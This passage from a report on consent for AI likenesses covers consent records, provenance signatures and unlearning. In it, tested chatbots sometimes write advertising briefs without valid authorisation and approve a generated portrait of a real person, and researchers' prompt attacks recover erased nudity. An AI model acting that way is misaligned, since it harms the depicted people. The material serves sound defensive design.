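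Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, notes that the standard is voluntary and gives nobody a new right to sue. The standard's main legal value is as evidence, because a dated refusal makes it harder for a company to claim it had no way of knowing. That evidence would count for more if the NO FAKES bill became law. Venable suggests that failing to check the registry might then show that a company knowingly disregarded someone's rights. The firm also warns that a studio could make "allowed with terms" a condition of employment. An entry made under that pressure would look the same as one an actor chose freely.

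### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

YouTube's likeness detection starts with one registered person and searches uploaded videos for their face, whereas a registry search compares one uploaded photo with everyone registered. YouTube requires a government identity document and a short video of the person's face, and can take up to five days to check them. It then looks for videos in which AI may have generated or altered the face, and the person can review the matches and request removal.

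YouTube began developing its likeness detection tool with Creative Artists Agency in 2024. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that YouTube extended the tool to a pilot group of politicians and journalists in March 2026. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* reports a later extension to all eligible creators aged 18 or over. People without a YouTube channel, such as Ana, would have to create one to use the tool.

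Wrong matches do less damage here because a person reviews each one. If YouTube compared Ana's face with ten million faces a day at the same one-in-a-million rate, she would get about ten wrong matches a day. They would take her a few minutes to review and would not lead to anyone using her likeness. But the tool finds a video only after someone has made and uploaded it, so it cannot replace consent before generation. A removal request may also fail, since YouTube permits parody and satire. Axios reports that creators had asked YouTube to remove relatively few videos, which may mean that most matches were harmless or that creators gave up on asking.

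The tool compares faces but not voices, so for now it would miss a cloned voice over stock footage. PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists* quotes a help page on plans to work on audio in 2026. YouTube also has to examine the faces of people who never enrolled to find those who did, which raises the same question under Article 9 as the EDPB's hotel example.

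### What silence should mean

Even a successful registry will have no entry for most people. If a million people joined the Human Consent Registry, they would be about one in 800 residents of the United States and the European Union combined. The rule for people who never enrolled therefore matters far more than the three settings.

If a system treats not enrolling as permission, people must register to protect themselves, and those who have never heard of the registry are unprotected. The Georgia court's approach to waivers weighs against this, since Ana cannot have given up a right by failing to fill in a form she didn't know about. Treating not enrolling as refusal protects everybody, but honest requesters are then refused nearly as often as under a ban on real faces.

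A third possibility is for the system to ask for verification when it has no record of whether the person consented or refused. Ren's experiment included requests with no licence on file and requests in which the marketing team claimed to have verbal permission. With the authorisation rule in their instructions, the five systems approved none of these 120 requests. They asked for verification in 53 and blocked the other 67. ChatGPT asked in 23 of its 24 cases, and the Chinese system Kimi in only 5 of 24. Both responses protect the depicted person, but only a request for verification gives an honest requester a way to continue.

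The same experiment suggests that recording a refusal is worthwhile even if silence already counts as no. When Ren removed the rule and asked for an advertising brief, the systems wrote the brief in 4 of 15 runs with no licence on file, in 5 of 15 with a claim of verbal permission, and in none after a recorded refusal. The numbers are small, and ChatGPT produced most of these briefs. Still, a provider that accepts attestations for some uses should let a recorded refusal override them, because only the refusal comes from the depicted person. The refusal should not block depictions that need no consent, or a minister could use the registry to stop cartoons.

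For depictions that need consent, the provider can hold the request and give the requester a link to pass on to the person in the photo. Whoever opens the link sees what the requester wants to make, agrees to a face check, and completes a live comparison with the uploaded photo. This requires no registry or search, and a friend or colleague could answer within minutes. The requester has to wait for an answer, and can't go ahead if the person can't be reached.

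This comparison still raises some of the legal problem. If the former patient opens the link himself, the provider compares his face with Ana's photo without her consent. But the provider makes one comparison, learns only that the two faces differ, and can delete the result at once. This intrudes on Ana much less than comparing her with a million people, and it stops him because his face would have to match hers.

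## Applying the permission to each output

Ana's grant has to determine which requests are allowed over the coming year, whereas approving a single video through a link settles only that video. The provider must therefore store her grant in a form that software can read and check every request against it.

### The consent record

The closest thing to a common format is ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023), a specification from two international standards bodies. It defines a consent record as information about a person's consent to the processing of their personal data, including when and how they accepted the notice about it. The organisation must keep the exact version of the notice the person saw. It can also give the person a consent receipt, which refers to the record or copies information from it. The person can use the receipt in a complaint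 even if the organisation no longer has the record. According to IsecT (2026), a security consultancy, the specification has been free to download since 2025, and a revision will probably turn it into a full international standard.

*Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* (Pandit, Krog and Lindquist, 2024) compares the specification's fields with the GDPR's requirements. The required fields include the purpose, the types of data, who else receives the data, how long the organisation keeps it and how the person can withdraw consent. The record also lists dated events, such as giving, confirming or withdrawing consent.

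This format describes what an organisation does with data, so it has no field for who may request a video of Ana or what she may be shown saying in it. Its language field holds the language of the notice, so "English" means that Ana read the consent screens in English and does not rule out a Polish video. If a record lists several purposes, one act of consent applies to them all, so Ana's separate answers about recording her, colleagues' videos and model training need separate records.

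Organisations may extend the format, so the provider can add what is missing. Ana's record for colleagues' videos might look like this:

| Part of the record | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | A random record number, a code in place of Ana's name, the version of the format | Finding the right record |
| Notice | The screens and sample clips she saw, and her answers to the three questions | Evidence if she later disputes the grant |
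| Parties | The provider and the clinic, with contact details, and a private way to reach Ana | Knowing whom to ask |
| Enrolment evidence | A pointer to the recording and the results of the identity checks | Showing that Ana gave the grant |
| Scope | The eight fields, the forbidden uses and the rule for unlisted requests | Deciding each request |
| Storage and withdrawal | Where the provider keeps the samples, for how long, and how Ana can withdraw | Ending the grant |
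| Events | Each grant, extension, narrowing or withdrawal, with its time and who made it | Knowing what is in force now |

Software needs a precise way to read the scope. The *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, from the web standards body W3C, provides a rights language for this, the Open Digital Rights Language. A policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties, and constraints limit when a rule applies. In W3C's examples, one constraint limits a permission to Germany, and another lets a user display a film only from 1 January 2019. Ana's end date becomes a constraint and her ban on advertising becomes a prohibition. Her right to watch the first video of each exercise becomes a duty that the clinic has to fulfil before release.

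ODRL can express the limit "an exercise from the clinic's exercise sheets", but a computer cannot determine from that expression alone whether a video meets the limit. An ordinary program can check the date, the requester's account and the patient's treatment plan and get a definite answer. Acts, content and purpose require judgement, which a provider will usually leave to an AI model. The provider should use the model only for those fields, because a model that also checked the end date could make a mistake that a simple comparison would not.

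### Signing and storing the record

If the clinic could edit the record, it could add Polish without asking Ana. Pandit and colleagues recommend access controls and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A digital signature on the hash also shows who vouched for the record. The provider's signature protects Ana from a dishonest clinic, but a dishonest provider could sign a record she never agreed to, so it would be better if she signed too, with a key only she holds. Pandit and colleagues describe such an arrangement for the EU's digital identity wallet, in which a person sets the limits of their consent, keeps the record in the wallet and gives the service a signed receipt.

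The record should not contain Ana's face or voice embedding. The clinic, auditors and Ana herself may all need to read the record, and a leaked embedding could help somebody imitate her face or voice.

The provider must also track which consent event is the latest. If Ana gave consent in January, withdrew it in May and gave it again in June, a program that stops at the first or second entry picks the wrong event. Pandit and colleagues favour a field that points to the event that set the current status. The system should read that field for every request, because a copy saved in the morning could miss a withdrawal at noon.

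### From a request to a decision

Each request ends in one of three ways: the system allows it, blocks it, or holds it and asks the depicted person. These steps lead to a decision:

1. Establish whom the output would show. If it needs nobody's consent, only the ordinary content rules apply.
2. Fetch that person's record from the provider's own store and read its current status. Block the request if the person has refused or withdrawn, or if the grant has expired. If there is no record, ask the person through a link that the requester passes on.
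3. Compare the request with the forbidden uses, and block it if one applies.
4. Compare the request with every field of the scope. If one doesn't fit, or the software cannot tell, ask the person.
5. Generate the output without releasing it. Check whose face and voice it contains, what it shows and what it says. Block it if it contains a forbidden use, and ask if it has gone outside the scope.
6. Ask the person if the grant requires their approval before release.
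7. Read the current status again, and allow the release only if the grant is still in force.
8. Log the decision and the reason for it.

If the person says yes, the procedure continues. If they say no or don't answer by a deadline, the request is blocked. The procedure checks forbidden uses before scope so that nobody asks Ana about the painkiller advertisement. It checks the status a second time because a held request may wait for days, and the status could change in that time.

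Ana's colleague asks for the calf-stretch video in Polish. The system has identified Ana as the person the video would show, her grant is in force, and no forbidden use applies, so the request reaches the fourth step. There the system holds it because it fits every field except language. Once Ana approves the translated script, the system can make the video for her alone. Once she approves the video itself, after a Polish speaker has listened to it, the system releases it if her grant is still in force.

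The system then records an event that allows this script in Polish. The next request for it goes through without a question, but a request for a shoulder exercise in Polish still prompts one. If the colleague had asked for the video "in Mrs Kowalska's own language", the software might have missed the problem in the request, but it could still have caught it by transcribing the output, which would be in Polish.

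The longer Ana needs to answer a question, the more unsure the software must be before it asks. For a 15-second question, the earlier threshold of one bad request in 2,400 still holds, but if she needs five minutes to check a script, the threshold rises to one in 120. AI models are unlikely to estimate such small chances reliably, so the software should ask about anything that isn't close to something she has already approved.

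The log should contain the time, the requester's account, the request, the version of the record that the system used, the decision, the field in the record that led to it and a hash of any output. If a patient complains about a video, the provider can use the log to check whether Ana's grant covered it. The log should also include blocked requests, because a manager who has tried the painkiller advertisement five times may try another service. Ana should be able to see the log, and her colleagues should know that she can. It doesn't need to include patients' names.

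A public registry can supply only part of this. Nikki Hexum, who runs the organisation behind the Human Consent Registry, says in Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness* that an entry also gives "the safe way to reach me if you need to ask". That contact route would make the third outcome possible for registered people who never enrolled with the provider.

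### Checking at generation instead of training

Much of the debate over consent and AI is about training data. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that consent to training can only be a yes or a no. A singer who lets a company train on her recordings has no direct control over who uses the model, for what or for how long. Once the company trains later models on the first model's output, it no longer needs her recordings.

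At generation, the user has to state what they want, so the system can compare the request with the singer's conditions. Hutiri and colleagues divide a request into descriptors, which name its subject, transformations, which change the subject, and qualifiers, which cover the quality, distribution and purpose of the result. In the Polish request, the descriptor is Ana explaining a calf stretch, the transformation is the translation, and the qualifier is that the video is for a patient with a sprained ankle. Each can have its own limit, which is not possible with a single yes to training.

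Qualifiers are the weak point because the system usually has to rely on the requester's statement that they are met. A colleague can say that a video is for patients and then post it publicly. The clinic's system can reduce this risk by showing the video only on the patient's page of the clinic's website, without a download option, although a colleague could still film the screen.

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose a system of two AI agents and a database called the Consent Registry. The User Intent Agent talks to the user to work out what they want and identifies any specific people or works involved. The Opt-in Agent determines whether anyone holds rights in them, queries the registry and compares the rights holder's conditions with the request. If the request meets them, generation starts, and the system logs it so that the rights holder can receive credit and payment. If it doesn't,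 the User Intent Agent explains why and helps the user change the request. The system treats anyone missing from the registry as having refused. Rights holders can set time limits, change or revoke their conditions, and get reports of who made requests.

The worked example uses conditions from a real partnership with the musician Grimes. A user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The song isn't in the registry, which is enough to stop the request. The request also breaks Grimes's conditions, which let people use her voice with their own original material but not to transform an existing song. The system suggests a version she allows, such as a song the user wrote. A single on/off setting for her voice could not have allowed the original song while refusing the cover.

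Hutiri and colleagues have only proposed this design and have not measured how often it would decide correctly. They acknowledge that users may try to trick the agents, that several rights holders in one song may disagree, and that nobody has settled who should run the registry. They also expect famous artists to benefit most, and they note that many artists oppose AI in their field on any terms. The design has no step for asking the rights holder about a doubtful case, so it would refuse Ana's Polish video. That is tolerable for a star with thousands of requests a day, but wasteful for a physiotherapist whose colleagues work nearby and could easily ask.

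### Five AI systems as the gatekeeper

Any design like this needs a model that can read a permission and apply it. Ren tested that ability in the November 2026 pilot, in which several systems assumed that a generated portrait showed an invented person. Ren was the only person depicted and had consented to the study in writing. The pilot covered 1,014 runs of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi, in the default versions on their websites.

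Each run gave a system an image, a request from a marketing team and a short licence record. The team wanted either a speaker portrait for a conference programme or a paid skincare advertisement. The record showed one of six situations: a licence for that purpose, a licence for only the other purpose, a licence for that purpose that the person had since withdrawn, a refusal, no licence, or the team's claim of verbal permission. In most runs the instructions included the rule requiring the person's valid authorisation for the stated purpose, and the system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification.

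With the rule in place, the systems never allowed a request in 540 runs of this experiment that lacked valid authorisation. In the main block, they also allowed all 60 requests that had a licence. Results were as good when Ren used an edited photo, and when Qwen and Kimi received the prompts in Chinese.

When Ren left out the rule and asked for an advertising brief and a caption, the systems wrote them without valid authorisation in 12 of 75 runs. ChatGPT accounted for nine of these, each time with a warning about the licence, but a warning doesn't stop anyone from using the finished brief. No system wrote a brief after a withdrawal, but three of 15 runs produced one when the licence covered only the conference programme. A provider therefore has to include the rule in every request rather than rely on the model's default behaviour.

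The mistake about the generated portrait appeared when Ren added a provenance record, which is data about how a file was made and changed. With the rule in place but no licence on file, the systems had allowed none of 29 requests. They allowed 5 of 30 when a provenance record accompanied the image, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the requester as the file's copyright owner. All 13 wrongly allowed requests involved the generated portrait.

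In nine of the 13 cases, the same answer that allowed the use also marked it as not authorised, so the systems had not mistaken the provenance record for a licence. They had decided that the rule did not cover a generated picture, although the portrait was recognisably Ren. Whose likeness a picture shows, where the file came from and who permitted its use are separate questions, and Ren points out that New York law treats them that way. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose "synthetic performers", a term that covers only digital humans who are not recognisable as a real person.

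This mistake is especially dangerous for Ana, because every video of her from this system is AI-generated. If the clinic labels its videos honestly and somebody uploads one to another service, the label could make that service more likely to reuse her face. Ren's remedy is to make the rule cover any depiction of an identifiable person, however it was made, and to identify the person before checking the depiction's origin. The decision procedure therefore starts with the person. A recorded refusal also helped. With the rule in place, the systems allowed none of 30 requests that came with both a provenance record and a refusal.

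The pilot relied on one face and ran each combination only three times, so its 540 runs cover far fewer than 540 situations. The systems made decisions and wrote briefs but generated no pictures. Claude, one of the systems under test, proposed how to classify the answers from the runs without the rule, and only Ren checked its proposals. Ren also works on a commercial project that licenses artists' likenesses for AI.

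The licence records were also easier to interpret than real ones. Each stated plainly that the person had granted, refused or withdrawn permission, and the uses were easy to tell apart, such as a conference programme and a skincare advertisement. The perfect score shows that current systems can follow a clear record, but it provides little evidence about how they would treat a request like the Polish video, where the record does not cover the requested use.

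In Ren's test, the record was text in the prompt. A real system must fetch it from the provider's store, because a "status: granted" line that the requester can type is only another attestation.

### What provenance records can carry

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Cameras and image generators that support it attach a signed block of data, called a manifest, to each file. A manifest can record which device or program made the picture, how it was edited and whether AI generated it. It can also carry a licence or a request not to train AI on the file.

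A manifest could therefore hold the number of Ana's consent record, and a hospital that receives one of her videos could ask the provider whether her grant covers that use. But a manifest does not show that she agreed. Its signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, so if a dishonest clinic signs a manifest that falsely claims Ana's permission, the signature will still be valid.

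Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that a valid manifest can omit the label for AI-generated pictures. They generated 500 images, each with a hidden watermark that software can detect in the pixels. They then signed the images with manifests that described only an edit in a photo program and left out the AI label, as the C2PA specification permits. The manifests were valid even though the watermarks identified the images as AI-generated. Checking both signals together classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped ones. This check would catch a careless editor, but not someone who removes the watermark first.

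The signatures themselves are also less reliable than they look. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the specification and the products that implement it, and concluded that C2PA does not yet achieve its own security goals. They found these problems:

- Checking programs do not have to look for revoked certificates, the credentials that a company cancels after someone misuses them. A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid.
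- An attacker can replace the timestamp on a file without detection.
- The signature doesn't cover some parts of a file. The researchers changed the location in a Google Pixel photo, and a checking program displayed the false one.
- Some files stop validating when certificates expire, including a picture from an Arizona government pilot after about a year.

Ana's permission ends on her last working day, so a dispute may depend on whether the clinic made a video before or after that day. Because of the timestamp problem, the date in the manifest cannot settle this, but the provider's log can. Google and the C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the researchers' remaining concerns.

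Many social media sites strip manifests from uploaded files. A consent record stored only in the file would be lost when someone reposted the file on one of these sites, so the provider should keep the record on its own systems and put only a reference in the file.

### Proving a match without revealing the face

A stripped file still shows a face, and a registry could compare that face with the people it lists. But the comparison normally needs both embeddings, and nobody should publish theirs. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to avoid this problem. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true without disclosing the secret. For example, it can prove that a person is over 18 without giving their date of birth.

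In their system, the secret is the registered embedding *q*. Whoever wants to use a picture computes its embedding *v* and sends that to the registry. The registry then proves that the two are close enough to count as the same face:

(*q*₁ − *v*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *v*₂)² + … + (*q*₅₁₂ − *v*₅₁₂)² ≤ *R*²

Here *R* is the largest distance that counts as a match. When both embeddings have length 1, the sum equals 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so this test is equivalent to the usual cosine comparison. Proving it takes little computation because it uses only subtraction, multiplication and addition. On a laptop, each proof took about 6.7 seconds to make and a third of a second to check.

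Speed is a problem only for searches. Proving a match against each of a million registered people would take one laptop about 77 days, so the method suits a requester who has named the person. Accuracy also limits searches. Awan and Collomosse tested five face-recognition models on 6,000 pairs of photos, setting each threshold so that the model accepted strangers as often as it rejected genuine pairs. The best model was wrong 1.18% of the time and the worst 10.22%. Even at 1.18%, a search through a million faces would return about 11,800 strangers. Better preparation of the photos would probably lower these rates, and a registry could choose a stricter threshold, but the proof can be no more accurate than the face matcher it relies on.

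The proof they timed also doesn't tie the secret *q* to the embedding that the person registered. It takes in only the picture's embedding and the threshold, so a dishonest prover could use the picture's own embedding as *q*, and the proof would always succeed. Awan and Collomosse's general definition includes this tie, but adding it to the face proof would take extra computing time. A dishonest registry could also hide a match by not producing a proof.

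The method protects only people who have registered. The provider has to compute an embedding of the uploaded face and send it to the registry as a public input, so the legal problem of scanning unregistered people remains. If Ana is in the registry, the proof establishes that the photo shows her, but the system still has to read her record to find out what she allows.

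## Ending the permission

Ana may allow something today and want it stopped next year. The provider can then change her record and refuse new videos, but it still has her stored recordings, and patients may have saved videos of her. People also disagree about whether she should be free to change her mind at all.

### Whether people must be able to withdraw

The Nuremberg Code let research subjects leave an experiment while it was running, and medical ethics has kept that rule. The argument for extending it to replicas is that every new video is a new performance. Ana's consent set aside the norm against putting words in her mouth, and once she withdraws that consent, it cannot justify new videos. Withdrawal also gives her a remedy for the temporality problem, because she can respond to changes she did not foresee when she enrolled.

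Article 7(3) of the EU's GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but under Article 17 the company must generally erase the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it.

The contract view treats consent as a commitment that binds both sides. Pistilli and Trevelin distinguish this from consent that gives access to something protected. Someone who has only given access may withdraw it, but someone who has made a promise usually may not. Defenders of irrevocable releases add that the power to make binding promises is part of a person's freedom, since an actor who could always back out would get fewer offers.

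Producers also rely on what they were promised. Suppose a studio has spent 18 months on a film in which an actor's replica plays the lead. If he could withdraw permission the day before the premiere, he could waste the work of several hundred people, or demand a second fee for not doing so. This is a good reason to protect the finished film, but not to let the studio make a sequel that nobody has started work on.

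Some European countries let people withdraw consent to the use of their image, subject to limits. Spain's 1982 law on honour, privacy and image lets a person revoke consent at any time, but they may have to compensate the other party for losses, including justified expectations. Portugal's Civil Code has a similar rule. German courts have generally expected a weighty reason, and have borrowed from a copyright rule that lets authors recall a licence if their convictions change, provided they pay compensation.

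Germany's Federal Labour Court applied this approach to an employee in 2015. A technician had agreed in writing to appear in his firm's promotional film, and after leaving he asked the firm to take it offline. The court held that his consent, which had no time limit, did not end with his job, and that he needed a plausible reason to revoke it. The American court decided the opposite about Colgate-Palmolive's former employee. Article 7(3) of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, lets people withdraw consent without a reason, but a company that relies on a contract instead of consent can argue that the article does not apply, so this approach still matters for paid performers.

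A provider can treat finished and future work differently. It should let people stop new generation of their likeness at any time, without a reason or a penalty. The parties can agree in advance that a finished film or advertisement stays in use unless the person has a serious reason to withdraw, such as a threat to their safety. Any compensation the person owes should be limited to the unearned part of the fee, because having to cover the producer's lost profits would make the right to withdraw worthless to most people.

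### Stopping new videos

Stopping new generation is fast and takes little work. The provider adds a withdrawal to the consent record, and the check before release catches any video already in progress. The stop takes longer if the clinic's own software keeps a copy of the permission. To limit the delay, the provider can issue permissions that expire after a minute unless the software checks the record again.

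Withdrawing should require less proof than enrolling. A false enrolment lets an impostor use someone else's likeness, while a false withdrawal only delays some videos until the person complains. The provider can therefore pause generation as soon as someone signed in as Ana asks. It should confirm her identity before it deletes anything, because nobody can undo a deletion.

### Deleting the stored face and voice

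Ana's likeness probably exists in more places than she knows. The provider holds her enrolment recording, the embeddings computed from it, the preview clips, and backups of all three. It can delete the working copies within hours, but it usually overwrites backups on a fixed schedule, so it should tell her how long that takes. It also has to keep a list of deletions, or restoring an old backup would bring her avatar back.

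The consent record and the log of requests should be kept for as long as anyone could sue over a video. They contain no face or voice, and Ana may need them to show that she never approved a bad instruction.

Complete deletion can also make Ana easier to copy. If the former patient uploads her photo a week later, a provider that has erased every trace of her face cannot recognise it. Voice systems have the same problem. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes TruS, a method that suppresses an opted-out speaker's voice during speech generation. It works without retraining, even for speakers who were not in the training data, but the system has to keep something that identifies each voice it suppresses.

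The provider should therefore ask Ana whether to delete everything or keep one embedding to block copies of her. Both choices are reasonable. The embedding would protect her on that service, but it could leak, and she may have withdrawn consent because she no longer trusts the company.

### Removing a person from a model

If the provider fine-tuned a small add-on on Ana alone, it can delete that file without affecting the original model. If it trained one add-on on ten physiotherapists, including Ana, it has to train a new one without her, which takes some computing time but is feasible. Neither step affects copies that somebody has already downloaded.

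A large model is much harder to change, because no part of it holds one person's face separately. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Suppose training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the total error over all the examples, and *M* is the set of examples that show one person. Ideal unlearning would produce

θ₋ₘ = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) over all examples i not in *M*

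where ℓ(θ; zᵢ) is the model's error on example zᵢ. Training again from scratch without *M* would produce such a model, but *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) notes that this is often computationally infeasible for large models. Unlearning methods instead make smaller changes that should bring the existing model close to θ₋ₘ. How close they come is often unclear. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes the accuracy of most unlearning methods as poorly understood and their fundamental limits as largely unknown.

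For image generators, researchers usually pursue the more modest goal of stopping a model from producing a chosen subject. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods into three kinds. Some train the model further until it no longer responds to the subject. Others calculate a single change to the model's parameters. The rest leave the parameters alone and steer each generation away from the subject, which works only while the model's operator keeps the steering on.

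Mansi and colleagues built a common test for 12 of these methods and found marked trade-offs between erasing a subject and preserving image quality. They tested the erasure of nudity rather than specific people, and nearly all the methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The results therefore give little indication of what a provider could do with a current video generator.

Erased content often returns when someone tries to recover it. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports attacks on four methods that had removed nudity from an image model. The attacker could see the model's internal workings and searched for prompts that would bring the nudity back. The attacks succeeded in 2.81% of cases against the strongest method and 76.35% against the weakest. An improved form of training cut those rates to 2.42% and 23.28%. That is progress, but people who have withdrawn their consent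 would be unlikely to consider the content removed if 23% of attacks can still recover it.

Tests on named people are narrower. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can be trained to stop depicting celebrities such as Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt. The researchers generate 64 pictures of the celebrity, edit each to show an unnamed man or woman, and train the model on the pairs. They then generate images from 64 new prompts containing the name and count how often recognition software still identifies the celebrity. They also check four other actors, because erasing one face can make the model worse at depicting others.

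A test of this kind shows whether the name still works, but users can also request a person without using the name. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) tests a prompt that describes Nintendo's character Mario as a stocky plumber with a red hat and a moustache, without naming him. Such descriptions can make a model produce the character even after the name has been erased. A singer with a famous costume would be vulnerable in the same way.

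Even perfect unlearning would not protect someone like Ana. The large model never learned her face, so there is nothing to remove, yet it can copy her from a photo. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) makes this argument about voice cloning and therefore trains the speech generator to produce a random voice when given a sample from an opted-out speaker.

A service that runs a generative model itself can check each output for the face of a person who has withdrawn consent, and block any match. A former fashion model, writing in The Interline's AI report for 2026, concludes that a face technically cannot be removed from an AI model. This is right about the model's parameters but too pessimistic about such a service.

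### Published videos and the 48-hour rule

A provider can delete existing videos from its own servers as quickly as it can stop new ones. Sora came close to doing this. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised enrolled people that they could delete any video containing their character, including other users' drafts. Once someone has posted a video elsewhere, removing that copy depends on the site that hosts it.

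In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires sites to remove nude or sexual images of identifiable people, real or generated, that were published without their consent. A site must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a signed request that identifies it, gives contact details and states in good faith that publication was not consensual. The site must also make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies". The Act makes publishing such images a crime, and for that offence it specifies that agreeing to the creation of an image does not show agreement to its publication.

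The Act offers less help to someone who changes their mind. A request must concern an image that "was published without the consent" of the person depicted. A woman who agreed to publication in 2026 and regrets it in 2027 cannot truthfully claim that. The Act does not cover Ana's exercise videos because they are not intimate.

The deadline may also lead sites to remove too much. A site is not liable for taking down lawful material in good faith, and the Act gives the uploader no procedure for objecting. This is an acceptable risk for sexual images, since wrongly removing an image usually does far less harm than wrongly leaving it up. The same rule would be bad for satire, because a politician could use it to remove an embarrassing but lawful video.

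The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the 48-hour rule on 19 May 2026. A day later it wrote to 12 companies that offered "nudify" tools and appeared to have no way for people to request removal. In the letter (2026), the FTC asked for a reply within 48 hours but said it was not making a formal finding. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC tells platforms to accept requests from people without an account and to give each request a tracking number. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests had gone unanswered. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act by early December 2026, so no court has yet decided what counts as a reasonable effort to find copies.

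Prosecutors have gone further with the criminal part. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized the web addresses of CFake and SOCFake, which it accused of publishing sexual deepfakes of famous women. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and arrested a man in Nice whom they accused of being an administrator. The seizure cut off about 4 million monthly views but could not delete what the sites' 200,000 account holders had already saved.

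### Fingerprints of known images

Someone who removes an image from one site often finds it on another. StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta, tries to prevent this without collecting the images. According to its *FAQ*, the person selects an intimate image of themselves, and software on their device turns it into a hash, or fingerprint. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which shares it with participating platforms. The platforms compare it with every image users upload and review any match under their own rules.

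For photos, StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, which are perceptual hashes. Unlike ordinary hashes, they change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. PDQ shrinks the picture, converts it to shades of grey and records the broad pattern of light and dark as 256 bits. Meta, which developed PDQ, suggests treating two pictures as the same if at most 31 bits differ. A resized copy usually matches, but a heavily cropped one may not. For videos, StopNCII uses MD5, an ordinary hash, so trimming a clip or saving it in another format prevents a match.

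By November 2025 StopNCII was protecting 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out that the service works only for known images. A woman can't hash a deepfake she has never seen, and the system does not recognise her face in a new one. It also does not cover encrypted messages or platforms that haven't joined.

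StopNCII also shows how hard it can be to take back a refusal. People can withdraw their hashes, but only with a case number and PIN that the service cannot recover, and platforms may keep blocking the image anyway. Its designers chose to store almost no personal information, which makes sense for victims of abuse. But a consent record needs a way to recover access, because Ana may lose her phone the week she wants to withdraw consent.

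Persistent reporting can remove most public copies of intimate images. According to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, the British helpline, which SWGfL also runs, reported 20,841 images for people who contacted it in 2025, and more than 94% of the images it reported have come down. That could still leave over a thousand online. Private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6% of the places where people had shared images. The helpline also logged 39 reports of images that British law does not treat as intimate but that are intimate by the standards of a particular culture, such as a picture of a woman without her usual headscarf.

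A new British law, the Crime and Policing Act, will require platforms to hash intimate images and share the hashes, according to Mortimer. No comparable duty exists for non-intimate videos, such as one of a clothed physiotherapist. A provider can make the videos it generates easier to find by storing a fingerprint of each one. OpenAI kept image and audio search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. With similar tools, Ana's provider could find public copies of her videos and report them, but the site hosting a copy could refuse to remove it.

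### When the service shuts down

Sora's app and website closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the version for software developers. Users could export what they had created, and OpenAI promised to permanently delete all data associated with their use of Sora after any final export period. The notice did not mention enrolled characters separately. That data presumably includes the face recordings of people who enrolled, but the notice gave no date for deleting it.

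The app's closure left requesters better off than the people depicted. A requester could export a video of a friend and keep it, but the friend lost the page that listed every video with their character and let them delete any they chose. Anyone who wanted to review those videos had to do so before the app closed.

A provider that closes should therefore end every grant, give enrolled people time to review the videos before anyone exports them, and announce a deletion date. Sales and bankruptcies also need a rule. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets sold. Ana's grant allows no onward reuse, so a buyer would have to ask her again, but this protects her only if the buyer receives her consent record along with her recording.

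### Expiry, renewal and death

An end date protects people who would never get around to withdrawing their permission. If Ana gives permission for a year and stops wanting it at a random point in that year, it will last another six months on average. Without an end date, it could last for decades.

Renewal should require Ana's explicit agreement. A month before the end date, the provider can write to her privately, show her a sample of the past year's videos, and describe anything the system can now do that it could not do when she enrolled. If she doesn't answer, the grant ends. Automatic renewal would treat her silence as consent, and European judges rejected pre-ticked boxes for the same reason. One request a year is unlikely to cause consent fatigue.

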